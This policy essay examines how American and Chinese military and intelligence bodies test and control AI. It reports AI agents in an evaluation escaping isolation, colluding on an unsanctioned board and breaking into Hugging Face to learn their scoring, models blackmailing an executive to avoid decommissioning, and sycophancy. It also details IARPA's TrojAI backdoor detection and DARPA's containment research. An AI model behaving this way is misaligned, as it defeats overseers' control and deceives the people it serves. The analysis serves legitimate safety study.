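For intelligence agencies, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* requires testing standards that are stricter where the risk is greater. The standards must cover safety and trustworthiness as well as performance, and apply as far as possible to public models running on classified networks. The agencies must also have a secure place to test models before buying them. Testing before purchase suits alignment better than testing afterwards, when an agency may already depend on the model. But the section sets no deadline, and its examples are machine translation and recognising objects in images, where the likely failures are mistakes rather than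 hidden aims. The agencies' progress is not publicly clear.

ARI, an advocacy group, claims credit for helping section 1533 survive negotiations between the House and the Senate. If the claim is right, people outside government had some influence, though they worked through legislators and without backing from customers or courts.

Congress may go further. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill for fiscal year 2027 that would put rules on human judgment into law while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also require reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons. The House committee's version would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and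 Planning*. The directive would then cover software like Lavender, which could otherwise fall outside it.

### Fewer people to do the checking

Someone has to test whether systems meet all these rules. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, sets testing standards, approves the test plans of major programs and reports independently on the results, though it does not run most tests itself. In 2010 it found Patriot too complex for its crews. Congress created the office in 1983 because lawmakers did not trust the services to judge their own weapons.

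In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46. He described much of its work as redundant or not required by law, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. Some reduction is defensible, because the services have their own test organizations and a second layer of review can add months without finding anything new.

But Directive 3000.09 gives this office several of the jobs that matter most for AI. It must develop realistic test standards for autonomous weapons, judge whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and decide what further testing a system needs when its software changes. This work was already likely to grow, because a commercial model can change every few weeks, while a missile's software may change once a year. Tests for hidden objectives would add more work, and they require specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

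The cut was easy partly because it does not break any of the rules. An official must rewrite a directive and brief Congress to delete the requirement to test an autonomous weapon, but can halve the staff without changing the directive. Section 1533 adds an assessment team, but its members already have other jobs, and many of them work for the offices that buy or use the systems. Trump's memorandum calls for an AI test range and special hiring powers, which could restore some capacity if Congress pays for them.

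### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The agents were highly competent and pursued something their operators had not asked for, so the incident looks like misalignment rather than unreliability.

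The Navy created SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program, 54 days after the submarine Thresher sank. If incidents also drive the adoption of alignment methods, the break-in should have had some effect on the Pentagon, which wants AI agents for cyber operations and buys models from OpenAI. The clearest federal action after the break-in came on 29 September, when the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them.

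A task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is to carry out the accord, which covers six leading developers. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure among the groups the force will consult. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it had adopted a charter by mid-October. But Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority.

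The order came two to three months after the break-in, but nothing public shows that the break-in prompted it. Officials may have been responding to the rapid progress of AI in general. The accord is aimed at companies, and no public order seems to have changed how the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies isolate their own agents. Directive 3000.09 would not have applied to the agents in July, because it excludes cyber capabilities. The day after the White House announcement, Hegseth unveiled his Autonomous Warfare Command.

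The strongest pressure on OpenAI came from outside the federal government. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in early December that the European Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped their test environments. A military program could classify the same kind of failure, and California and the Commission would probably not learn of it.

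The response was weaker than the one to the loss of the Thresher, perhaps because nobody died, the victim was a private company, and another private company owned the agents. An agent that broke out of a Pentagon network and disabled a ship's systems would be a better test. Still, the break-in suggests that a military may not learn much from an accident at its supplier, even when the military uses the same models.

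### Whether companies' methods would lower the standard

The accord may also influence who sets the standards. Clayton may let industry leaders establish a self-regulatory organization for safety and security, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Heidy Khlaaf had objected to companies judging the risks of their own products. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West argue more broadly that AI companies and AI safety groups have replaced established safety engineering with vaguer terms and methods. If armed forces accept these terms and methods, military systems will have to meet a lower standard than before, and the public will have had no say.

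Directive 3000.09 requires designers to follow an established and demanding standard, Military Standard 882E. Under it, engineers rate each hazard by how severe it would be and how likely it is. On the standard's example scale, an event counts as improbable only if its probability is below one in a million. Engineers can rarely calculate such a figure for software, so they consider how much control the software has and how much harm its failure could do. Software that could cause a death with no chance for anyone to intervene needs the most thorough checks, which include analysis of its design and code as well as testing.

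A large language model fits this safety requirement badly because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and no engineer can read through them to find the rule by which it selects a target. AI companies offer other evidence, such as experts' attempts to provoke bad behaviour, or the share of trials in which a model misbehaves. A rate of one in 1,000 is a thousand times worse than one in a million, though it might look good in a company's report. A Pentagon official who wanted to field the model quickly could accept the company's evaluation and declare the requirement met.

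The older methods also have a gap. They check a system against its specification, and a model that has learned the wrong objective may satisfy the specification in every test. Company researchers have at least developed ways to look for such objectives, examine a model's internal activity, and see whether it behaves differently when it suspects a test. Military Standard 882E was not written to find the misalignment in military systems that Apollo Research warns about. If the military dropped the companies' methods because they are immature, it would have no test for this misalignment.

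Both arguments can be right because they concern different uses of the same evidence. Searching a targeting system for hidden objectives makes it safer if the system must still pass the old requirements, but less safe if the search replaces them. Such substitution is a real danger at the Pentagon, which lists test and evaluation among its possible "blockers". It matters less for a model that drafts reports, since the old standard hardly applied to office software and a company's tests are better than nothing. If a model that selects targets failed the old standard, that would be a good reason to keep the final decision with a person, however well the model had done in its developer's evaluations.

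## Intelligence agencies and state-funded research on trustworthy AI

In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a program to find hidden triggers in AI models. No customer or court had asked for it, and nobody knew of an enemy that had planted such a trigger. Research like this is some of the best evidence that security agencies will pursue alignment methods for their own reasons. But funding research is easier than adopting a safeguard, since a grant doesn't delay operations.

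### The model as an insider

Intelligence agencies have long worried about betrayal by their own staff, so they vet the people they hire, limit each person to the secrets the job requires, and watch for odd behaviour. A model that searches and summarises an agency's files has the access of a trusted employee.

CNAS describes a June 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers put leading models in simulated companies, let them read employees' email and send their own, and tested how they would use this access. In one scenario, a model discovered that an executive was having an affair, which it could use to avoid being decommissioned. Leading models regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics reasonably called the scenarios unrealistic, but the behavior is still a security concern, as it would be if an employee did the same in a training exercise.

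A model with a planted trigger resembles an agent recruited by a foreign service, who does ordinary work well until a handler gives the signal. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An enemy could train it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

The comparison is limited because a recruited agent meets a handler and takes money, both of which investigators can trace. If a model picked up the wrong objective in ordinary training, there is no handler to find. But investigators can copy a model, run it thousands of times and examine its internal numbers, which they cannot do with a person.

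### How TrojAI tested its detectors

TrojAI began with the problem of an agency that buys a finished model but cannot see how the supplier trained it. The agency wants to know whether the model contains a trojan, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. According to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, research began in 2020, and IARPA extended the program in 2022 to cover removing trojans as well as finding them. The research teams finished in December 2024.

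The program's testers, led by the standards institute NIST, trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models included image classifiers, malware detectors and language models. In each round, the research teams practised on some of the models and then submitted a detector as sealed software. NIST ran it on models the teams had never seen, on machines cut off from the internet, so nobody could inspect the models by hand to help the detector.

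Most teams used one of two approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's numerical weights. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input, such as a coloured patch on an image, that reliably pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. It needs much more computing power but was arguably more successful.

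One of the main scores was the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model would get a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. These are the best results from trigger inversion in five of the rounds:

| Task of the models | Round | Hidden test models | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
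| Judging the sentiment of a text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Finding objects in images | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Spotting hackers' network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Generating text | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

A team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts achieved one of the perfect scores on text generation. Given the first word of the fixed response it was trained to produce, a trojaned model predicts the remaining words with unusual confidence, even without the trigger. The team's detector therefore tries every word in the model's vocabulary as a first word and checks whether the model completes the sentence with suspiciously high confidence.

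### What the detectors could not do

A perfect score on 12 models is weak evidence, and those models had triggers that worked more than 95 percent of the time. Testers also tried the four best detectors on language models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. An enemy might be content with an unreliable trigger if the model will meet it many times. (Detectors for an earlier question-answering task lost little accuracy in a similar test.)

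False alarms would also be a bigger problem in service than in the tests, where half the models had trojans. Suppose an agency screens 10,000 models, of which 10 have trojans. Its detector catches 90 percent of the trojaned models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the clean ones:

10 × 0.9 = 9 trojaned models flagged

9,990 × 0.1 = 999 clean models flagged

Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged models would contain a trojan, and staff might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

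Researchers could weaken trojans but could not be certain of removing them. One of the better methods, tested on image classifiers, still let about 7 percent of triggered images cause the wrong output. Reese and colleagues consider today's large language models a security crisis, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a particular word. They also list advanced reasoning models and AI agents among the gaps in the program's work.

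TrojAI seems to have produced research rather than tools that agencies use. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, program manager Kristopher Reese counted more than 150 publications. He hoped someone would create an organization to certify AI models, as Underwriters Laboratories does for electrical goods, or develop antivirus software for them. But he named no agency that was using a detector, and the final report's section on government impact lists none either, though an agency could be using one in secret. Researchers did run detection methods on models from public collections and found no coordinated attacks.

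### Whether the same tools find misalignment

TrojAI was mainly about enemy tampering, but Reese and colleagues found that models can also develop trojans without tampering. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may learn to rely on the grass to recognize them. The agent that ran past the coin made the same kind of mistake. Trigger inversion can find some of these "natural trojans" because it searches for inputs that mislead the model, whatever caused the weakness.

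Other TrojAI methods rely on conditions that may not hold when looking for misalignment. Weight analysis works best with clean models for comparison. If ordinary training produces the wrong objective, other models trained the same way may share it. The Purdue and Massachusetts method needs a fixed response, but a misaligned model could pursue its objective through different actions each time.

The testers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to recognise when a trojan was active. The probes scored 0.998 on average if the planted response came immediately after the trigger, but only 0.865 if it could appear anywhere later in the text. Misaligned behaviour may be even less closely tied to a particular cue. The testers also had labelled examples of each trigger to train on, and nobody has such examples for an undiscovered objective.

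Records of a model's origin help even less. They can prove that nobody altered the model after the developer finished it, but not that the developer's training went as intended. Containment probably carries over best, because a barrier that stops a model from sending files out of a network works whether an enemy planted the behaviour or training produced it by accident.

### DARPA's programs

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term research for the Pentagon, has much more money for AI. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* reports that the agency has invested more than $2 billion since 2018, though this covers AI for national security in general, not just work on trustworthiness.

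DARPA's SABER program is meant to build a team that attacks the military's own battlefield AI to find weaknesses an enemy could exploit. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) presented the program to potential bidders in March 2025. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* calls the security risks of such systems in operation "largely unknown". According to DARPA, Bastian, an Army officer who manages the program, has said there is no well-developed way to test fielded systems for these weaknesses. SABER began three months after TrojAI's research teams finished, so their detectors had apparently not met this need.

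CLARA, DARPA's program for high-assurance AI, took proposals until April 2026. It combines learned predictions with rule-based reasoning, which should make a system's conclusions easier to check. Military Aerospace's *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists planning military operations as one possible use.

AI Forge comes closest to alignment research. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led program on understanding, controlling and securing AI. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) set out the research agenda in June, after a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies.

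The agenda directly addresses misalignment, describing failures that arise because developers specified the wrong goal or because a model learned a goal that no longer fits when the situation changes. DARPA wants models that stop and ask for guidance when the stakes are high, and sandboxes (closed environments for running AI agents) designed on the assumption that the agent inside may be misaligned. Other projects would test for deception and drifting goals in ways that agents cannot easily recognise.

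DARPA, a military agency, says it funds this alignment research because the problems have no immediate commercial payoff and companies neglect them, which is the reverse of the commercial argument. An agency that wants a budget has an incentive to say that companies neglect these problems, but CNAS also expects companies to underinvest. AI Forge is therefore good evidence that the American state wants alignment methods without outside pressure, although the White House, not DARPA, ordered the program.

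DARPA wants containment that does not make a mission less effective, and it does not treat alignment as a reason to hold systems back. An enemy could corrupt AI that keeps learning in the field through the data it learns from, but according to the agenda, the benefits of such AI outweigh the risks and researchers must solve the security problems.

The projects are small by military standards. Marge (2026), in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, offered universities $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects of up to a year. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the program's web page, reports nearly 130 responses. If each led to a $3 million project, the total would be about $390 million, or less than 1 percent of the $55 billion the Pentagon requested for one group working on autonomous systems. GovSignals, which hosts the program's portal, lists a second set of challenges that includes controlling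 AI that does research on its own. The portal still gave 23 October 2026 as the date for a new schedule, so it is too early to expect results in fielded systems.

### How the agencies use models

Intelligence agencies had access to Claude from 2024, but there is little public information about how they use the most capable models, including which ones the CIA and NSA now rely on.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum and the testing standards in section 6603 both apply to intelligence agencies, but neither specifies how to determine whether a model has the intended objectives.

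*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes a stricter rule for military systems, under which alignment would be the first of five tests a system must pass before it is fielded. A system that recommended a forbidden action during testing would fail. Browne works for the Air Force and Bailey for the National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence staff, but their proposal is not official policy. They concede that it is hard to say how much alignment is enough, and that tight constraints could make a system less effective.

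### Why intelligence agencies might care less

The insider comparison may overstate how much agencies worry in practice. A model that drafts intelligence assessments does not fire weapons, and an analyst can discard an answer they doubt. But an analyst can't tell from a summary alone that the model left out an important report. Browne and Bailey therefore count consistently skewed or missing information as an alignment failure.

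Secrecy also shields an agency from the consequences of some errors. If a model wrongly links a traveller to a terrorist group, the traveller may never learn why border officials stopped him. The agency bears little of the harm from that mistake, but most of the harm when a foreign service gets into its files. The adoption rule therefore predicts that an agency will spend more readily on finding planted triggers than on preventing mistakes about outsiders. American agencies did fund research on tampering about six years before AI Forge took up misalignment, though models were weaker in 2019, so the agencies also had less reason to worry about misalignment then.

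Linking a model to more databases helps an intelligence agency find connections between pieces of intelligence, but it conflicts with security officers' usual practice of keeping secrets apart to limit damage. AI Forge's agenda includes stopping agents that work across several classification levels from leaking information between those levels, which suggests that officials expect to grant such broad access.

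Public reporting of failures has so far concentrated on companies. In August 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". In October, the Super Intelligence Force told AI labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The force's leader, Jay Clayton, also oversees the intelligence agencies. He might hear about it if a model misbehaved inside one of them, but the public probably would not.

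## The Chinese military and AI that must obey the Party

The argument from the chain of command is most likely to hold in China. The country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Chinese Communist Party rather than to the state, and their first duty is to obey the Party. An AI system with aims of its own would threaten that arrangement, so China's leaders have a political reason to want controllable AI as well as the military reasons they share with the Pentagon. Chinese officers and researchers have written a good deal about the problem but have published very little about how the PLA tests its AI.

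### Loyal officers and loyal software

Most PLA officers are Party members, and a unit's commander shares authority with a political officer. Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, chairs the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. According to *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (Metcalf, 2022), the Party treats even military ethics as a political matter and holds that a soldier behaves well by following the Party's guidance.

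Autonomous weapons fit badly into this system. At some point the operator has to hand control to the software, which PLA doctrine did not accept when Metcalf wrote. A political officer can watch a colonel for signs of disloyalty and report him, but has no similar way to judge a model. Metcalf thinks the army's main problem is how to benefit from autonomy while giving the Party the absolute control it demands.

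The Party does not fully trust its officers either. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the military with substantial operational experience. That left two people on a commission designed for seven (Lim 2026, *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*). One is Xi, and the other is a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

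The purges could make AI more attractive to the Party. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, covering uses from command to targeting. Lim reports that they have argued elsewhere that China's leaders may want AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* makes a similar suggestion about corruption in the senior ranks.

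In the nuclear cases, leaders who feared their own officers kept the ability to launch for themselves. AI might similarly let Xi rely less on generals he distrusts for ordinary military planning. But he would then depend on a system that the Party cannot check with its usual methods, such as vetting and informants. That should give him a strong interest in steerability, provided someone is willing to tell him when a system lacks it.

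### Chinese research before ChatGPT

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) is the best survey of what Chinese specialists thought about these risks, but it is now dated. It reviews 130 Chinese journal articles published from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote another 16. Nearly all of these articles predate ChatGPT, so they deal mostly with image recognition, drones and autonomous weapons.

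Many of the authors did not trust the technology. They worried that commanders would ignore advice that a system could not explain, that humans might lose control of a weapon and start or widen a war, and that AI might attack civilians or China's own troops. They still wanted China to develop military AI, which they saw as its best chance of overtaking the United States.

They also criticized Chinese testing. Some pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and others complained that the army had no testing standards. Training data was another weakness, because China has not fought a war in more than four decades and its exercises are milder than combat. A model trained on exercises could learn patterns particular to them instead of how the enemy fights, much as the agent in the coin experiment learned to run to the right.

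Enemy jamming can cut a drone off from its operator, so some authors recommended giving drones more autonomy, while others preferred to improve the radio links. An army that chooses autonomy for this reason accepts weaker control by its commanders to keep fighting.

Metcalf found that a few Chinese military writers went further. In 2019, specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science warned that a superintelligence might improve itself and end up controlling society or enslaving humanity. None of the writers Metcalf examined discussed the Party's interests when writing about AI ethics, and he suggests that they may have taken those interests for granted.

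### Flattery and false reports

More recent evidence comes from *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles and counted those that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander. There were 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Much of the increase reflects growing coverage of AI, since the number of articles mentioning it rose from 967 to 2,513. The share of those articles that affirmed the commander's authority rose from about 5 percent to 6 percent.

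Lim's method counts phrases such as "the commander decides." That phrase may express a real rule about AI, and it also protects officers' jobs at a time when Xi may want machines to do more of their work.

In June 2026 the newspaper raised a problem much closer to technical alignment. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that it called AI "sycophancy", a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong, a "severe threat" to military decisions. The newspaper partly blamed training on human feedback. If people give better ratings to answers they like, a model may learn to please them when its developers wanted it to be accurate. More capable models might be more sycophantic, because they are better at guessing what a general wants to hear.

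In November, *PLA Daily*'s *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) ("A closer look at uncertainty in intelligentized command") warned that AI had hidden uncertainty in every link of the command chain rather than removing it.

Officers can flatter their superiors too. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", which suggests that the leadership knows some units exaggerate their readiness. If planners train a model on those units' reports, or give it the reports as input, it will inherit the exaggeration. Lim found well over a hundred *PLA Daily* articles that discussed both AI and data integrity, but none that mentioned how purges might encourage officers to lie. An editor could hardly publish such an article, so officers may have noticed the problem even though they cannot discuss it openly.

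The same fear could affect safety testing. An officer who finds that a favoured AI system misbehaves has to decide whether to report it while his superiors are disappearing. Saunders, in *PLA Watch #17*, says one of Xi's options is to strengthen monitoring so that officers are too scared to be corrupt. That might also make them too scared to report a failure, in which case the Party would underestimate the risk and might reject a safeguard it needed.

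### DeepSeek in the army

In 2025 the PLA began asking suppliers for tools built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a Jamestown Foundation paper (Cheung and Lau, 2025), identifies dozens of procurement documents that named DeepSeek within six months. DroneXL (2025), citing the same foundation, reports only a dozen tenders for the year, with only one naming Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. Both figures are tiny for a procurement platform that publishes around 25,000 notices a day, though the PLA probably keeps its most sensitive purchases off it.

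In one of these notices, from March 2025, a military unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training system that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Intelligence is another likely use. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* concludes that the PLA very likely uses foreign models too, including ones from Meta and OpenAI. It also describes a state-owned defence institute's patent application for a model trained on reports from human sources, intercepted signals and satellite imagery.

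Requests and patents show what the army wants, which may differ from what it has. Reuters reviewed hundreds of these documents but could not establish whether all the products existed, according to its report in The Jerusalem Post. The evidence of AI use in office and laboratory work is firmer. In May 2025 a senior aircraft engineer who had helped develop two Chinese fighter jets said his team was using DeepSeek in its research.

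Chinese military researchers disagree about how far to trust these models. Supporters like DeepSeek because it runs on Chinese chips and frees the army from Western suppliers. Critics report that its V3 model sometimes produces unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The model may be unreliable, or its training may have made it favor attacks more than its operators do. The published evaluations cannot show which explanation is right, since some used samples too small to support firm conclusions.

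Some researchers who favour wide use propose having several parties check the model, adding watermarks that trace where it came from, and identifying its users more strictly. These measures would help against tampering and intruders, but only the checks could reveal a wrong objective, and only if the parties looked for one.

The PLA does not appear to have published any rules for testing language models. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* notes that China has not adopted formal principles for military AI, whereas the United States did so in 2020. The Chinese institutes that support DeepSeek say its advantages must hold up under the army's own verification, so a secret procedure may exist.

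The army does at least check its suppliers' paperwork. In February 2026 it banned Shanxi 100 Trust for a year for submitting falsified bidding materials. The company had won one of the largest contracts for DeepSeek tools. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) calls this kind of fraud common in Chinese military procurement. A supplier that falsifies a bid might also falsify safety tests, so the army would need to repeat the important tests itself.

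No Chinese AI company is known to have challenged the army as Anthropic challenged the Pentagon. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the security services on request. The army does not need to ask for help with a downloadable model such as DeepSeek, because it can retrain the model itself to remove any refusals it dislikes.

### Censorship, obedience and alignment

Chinese officials often call for AI that is "controllable", a word that can cover three different aims. Suppose a general asks a planning model whether a landing force is ready to sail.

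Political censorship restricts what the model may say. DeepSeek's public chatbot, for example, declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings. Similar censorship would keep the model from writing that the purges had left the force without experienced commanders. An obedient model follows the general's instructions, even if he tells it to rewrite a discouraging estimate. A model aligned in the technical sense would give an accurate estimate, if that is what its developers intended.

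Censorship could support alignment in two ways. Developers use similar techniques to keep a model away from forbidden subjects and to make it follow instructions, so practice at one may help with the other. Political reviewers might also delay a model until someone had tested it, a power that Hegseth's January memo did not give anyone at the Pentagon.

But a model can pass a political review and still have the wrong objective. Zhong (2026) makes this point in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's leading journal. Discussing the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, Zhong writes that even if every sentence an AI system produces is safe, its actions as a whole may not be. An agent can combine hundreds of small steps into something its designers never imagined. Zhong recommends setting clear limits on what agents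 may decide and keeping records of what they do.

Censorship may also weaken alignment directly. A developer who trains a model to avoid politically unwelcome facts teaches it that some true answers are wrong. The model might apply that lesson only to the forbidden subjects, or it might learn to withhold bad news from powerful people generally. The second outcome would worsen the sycophancy that *PLA Daily* has warned about. How far models generalise this way is an open question, but the army would have good reason to test for it.

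There is interest in China in political control of AI. According to The Common Sense's *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems*, a deputy head of Beijing's propaganda department called in *Study Times*, a newspaper close to the Party, for stronger "value guidance over algorithms". The Common Sense is a minor outlet, and the official was discussing AI in society rather than in weapons.

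Obedience to commanders can also conflict with the Party's interests, because a model that obeyed every general would obey one planning a coup. The Party therefore has reason to want a model that refuses military orders from anyone without its approval, much as China reportedly uses special codes to prevent an unauthorized nuclear launch. The Pentagon also has reason to want a model that refuses orders from intruders, but it fears its own generals less. Such refusals would protect the Party's leadership but not foreign civilians. No public source shows that the PLA has built such a model.

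### What China has promised

China's most specific public commitment came on 16 November 2024, when Xi and President Biden met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Five months earlier, Bresnick had suggested talks between the two countries on limiting AI in nuclear command.

The statement was a political declaration, not a treaty. It created no inspections and did not define human control. It also did not forbid using AI to detect an attack or recommend a response, so a leader who launched because of a model's false warning would still have made the decision himself. Xi gave up little by agreeing to it, because a leader who wants sole authority over nuclear weapons does not want to share it with software. The same could be said of Biden. Still, officials in both countries can cite the explicit promise if someone later proposes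 a program for automatic launch.

China's other statements are broader. In December 2021 it submitted a paper on military AI to a United Nations conference, calling on countries to ensure that new weapons comply with international law and to prevent their misuse. In July 2026 Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* ("Strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and control") by Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), which the PLA's website carried, quotes this passage. The article discusses AI in general and contains no rule for weapons.

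A spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense warned on 11 March 2026 against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, in *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("Human primacy must be upheld in military applications of AI"). He was criticising the United States, in answer to a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI.

### How far to trust the published caution

Published caution could reflect what the army does, a debate among specialists, or a message for foreigners. The March statement looks most like a message, since the ministry issued it in English as well as Chinese and aimed it at a rival. The journal articles in Bresnick's survey are stronger evidence of real concern, because their authors were writing in Chinese for other specialists. But many of those authors had no access to secret programs, and Bresnick does not claim that they influenced the army. Chinese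 writers also often approach sensitive subjects indirectly. Metcalf explains that a PLA researcher may summarise Western worries about autonomous weapons instead of stating his own, so it is hard to tell whether he is giving a warning or only reviewing the literature.

*PLA Daily* is good evidence of what the military leadership allows officers to read, and it publishes enthusiasm about AI as well as caution. In an essay published there on 25 November 2026, *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to be first on the intelligentization track"), Zhang Xicheng (2026) argues that failing to respond to the new technology is itself the greatest risk. Hegseth made nearly the same argument in his January memo. Zhang also wants the army to try its AI in realistic exercises against an opponent before relying on it. Such exercises would expose many kinds of unreliability, but Zhang is concerned with winning battles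 and does not mention hidden objectives.

It is not publicly known whether the PLA has a secret counterpart to Directive 3000.09 or a team that looks for hidden objectives in DeepSeek's models. It is also not known which models its combat units use, or whether one has already caused an accident. Congress and the press exposed failures involving American nuclear weapons, but China has no independent legislature or press to do the same. The lack of published tests is therefore only weak evidence that the PLA does not test its systems, and the lack of reported failures is even weaker evidence that they work as intended.

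## A secret state project to build highly capable AI

The agencies described so far bought their AI from companies or downloaded it. A government could also build the most capable systems itself, in secret, much as the United States built the atomic bomb. Commercial customers' demands would not have shaped the model's training, so the government would need its own reasons to invest in alignment.

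### Aschenbrenner's proposal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He thought the leading labs might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon as Boeing does, and that a few hundred core researchers might move to a secure site. He did not expect outright nationalization.

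Aschenbrenner's first concern was that Chinese spies could easily steal a startup's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He thought only a government could provide the vetting, monitoring and physical protection needed to stop them. Theft would make American caution pointless, because the thieves could run the same model with fewer precautions.

He also wanted what he called a "sane chain of command". He argued that superintelligence would be a weapon, and that democracies do not let chief executives command weapons that powerful. He added that the laws, courts and customs that restrain the American government had lasted for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs had failed their first test.

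A merged project could also slow down at a dangerous moment, which competing labs could do only by agreement. Aschenbrenner imagined officials who are considering a three-month delay to the next training run after ambiguous alignment tests. They then learn that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He was not confident that a government would handle this well, but he expected startups to do worse. A chain of command does not guarantee that the officials would choose the delay. The Navy faced a much easier choice with the submarine Thresher and sent it to sea despite the faulty joints.

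By December 2026 the leading American labs were still private companies, and the White House had signed an accord with them instead of merging them. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. A secret project could already exist, but Aschenbrenner expected the one he forecast to cost trillions of dollars, which would be hard to hide.

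### Secrecy and concentrated power

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, questions most of these benefits. A merger would stop American labs from racing one another, but China might respond by merging its own. If Washington had justified the project as a way to beat China, pausing it would be politically difficult. Competition also leads companies to look for faults in their rivals' models and to publish safety research to appear more responsible, and a merger would end this.

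The effect on security is also uncertain. One project is easier to guard than several, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind (described in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). A project that postponed its safety research until it had nearly built powerful AI would therefore have little time for it.

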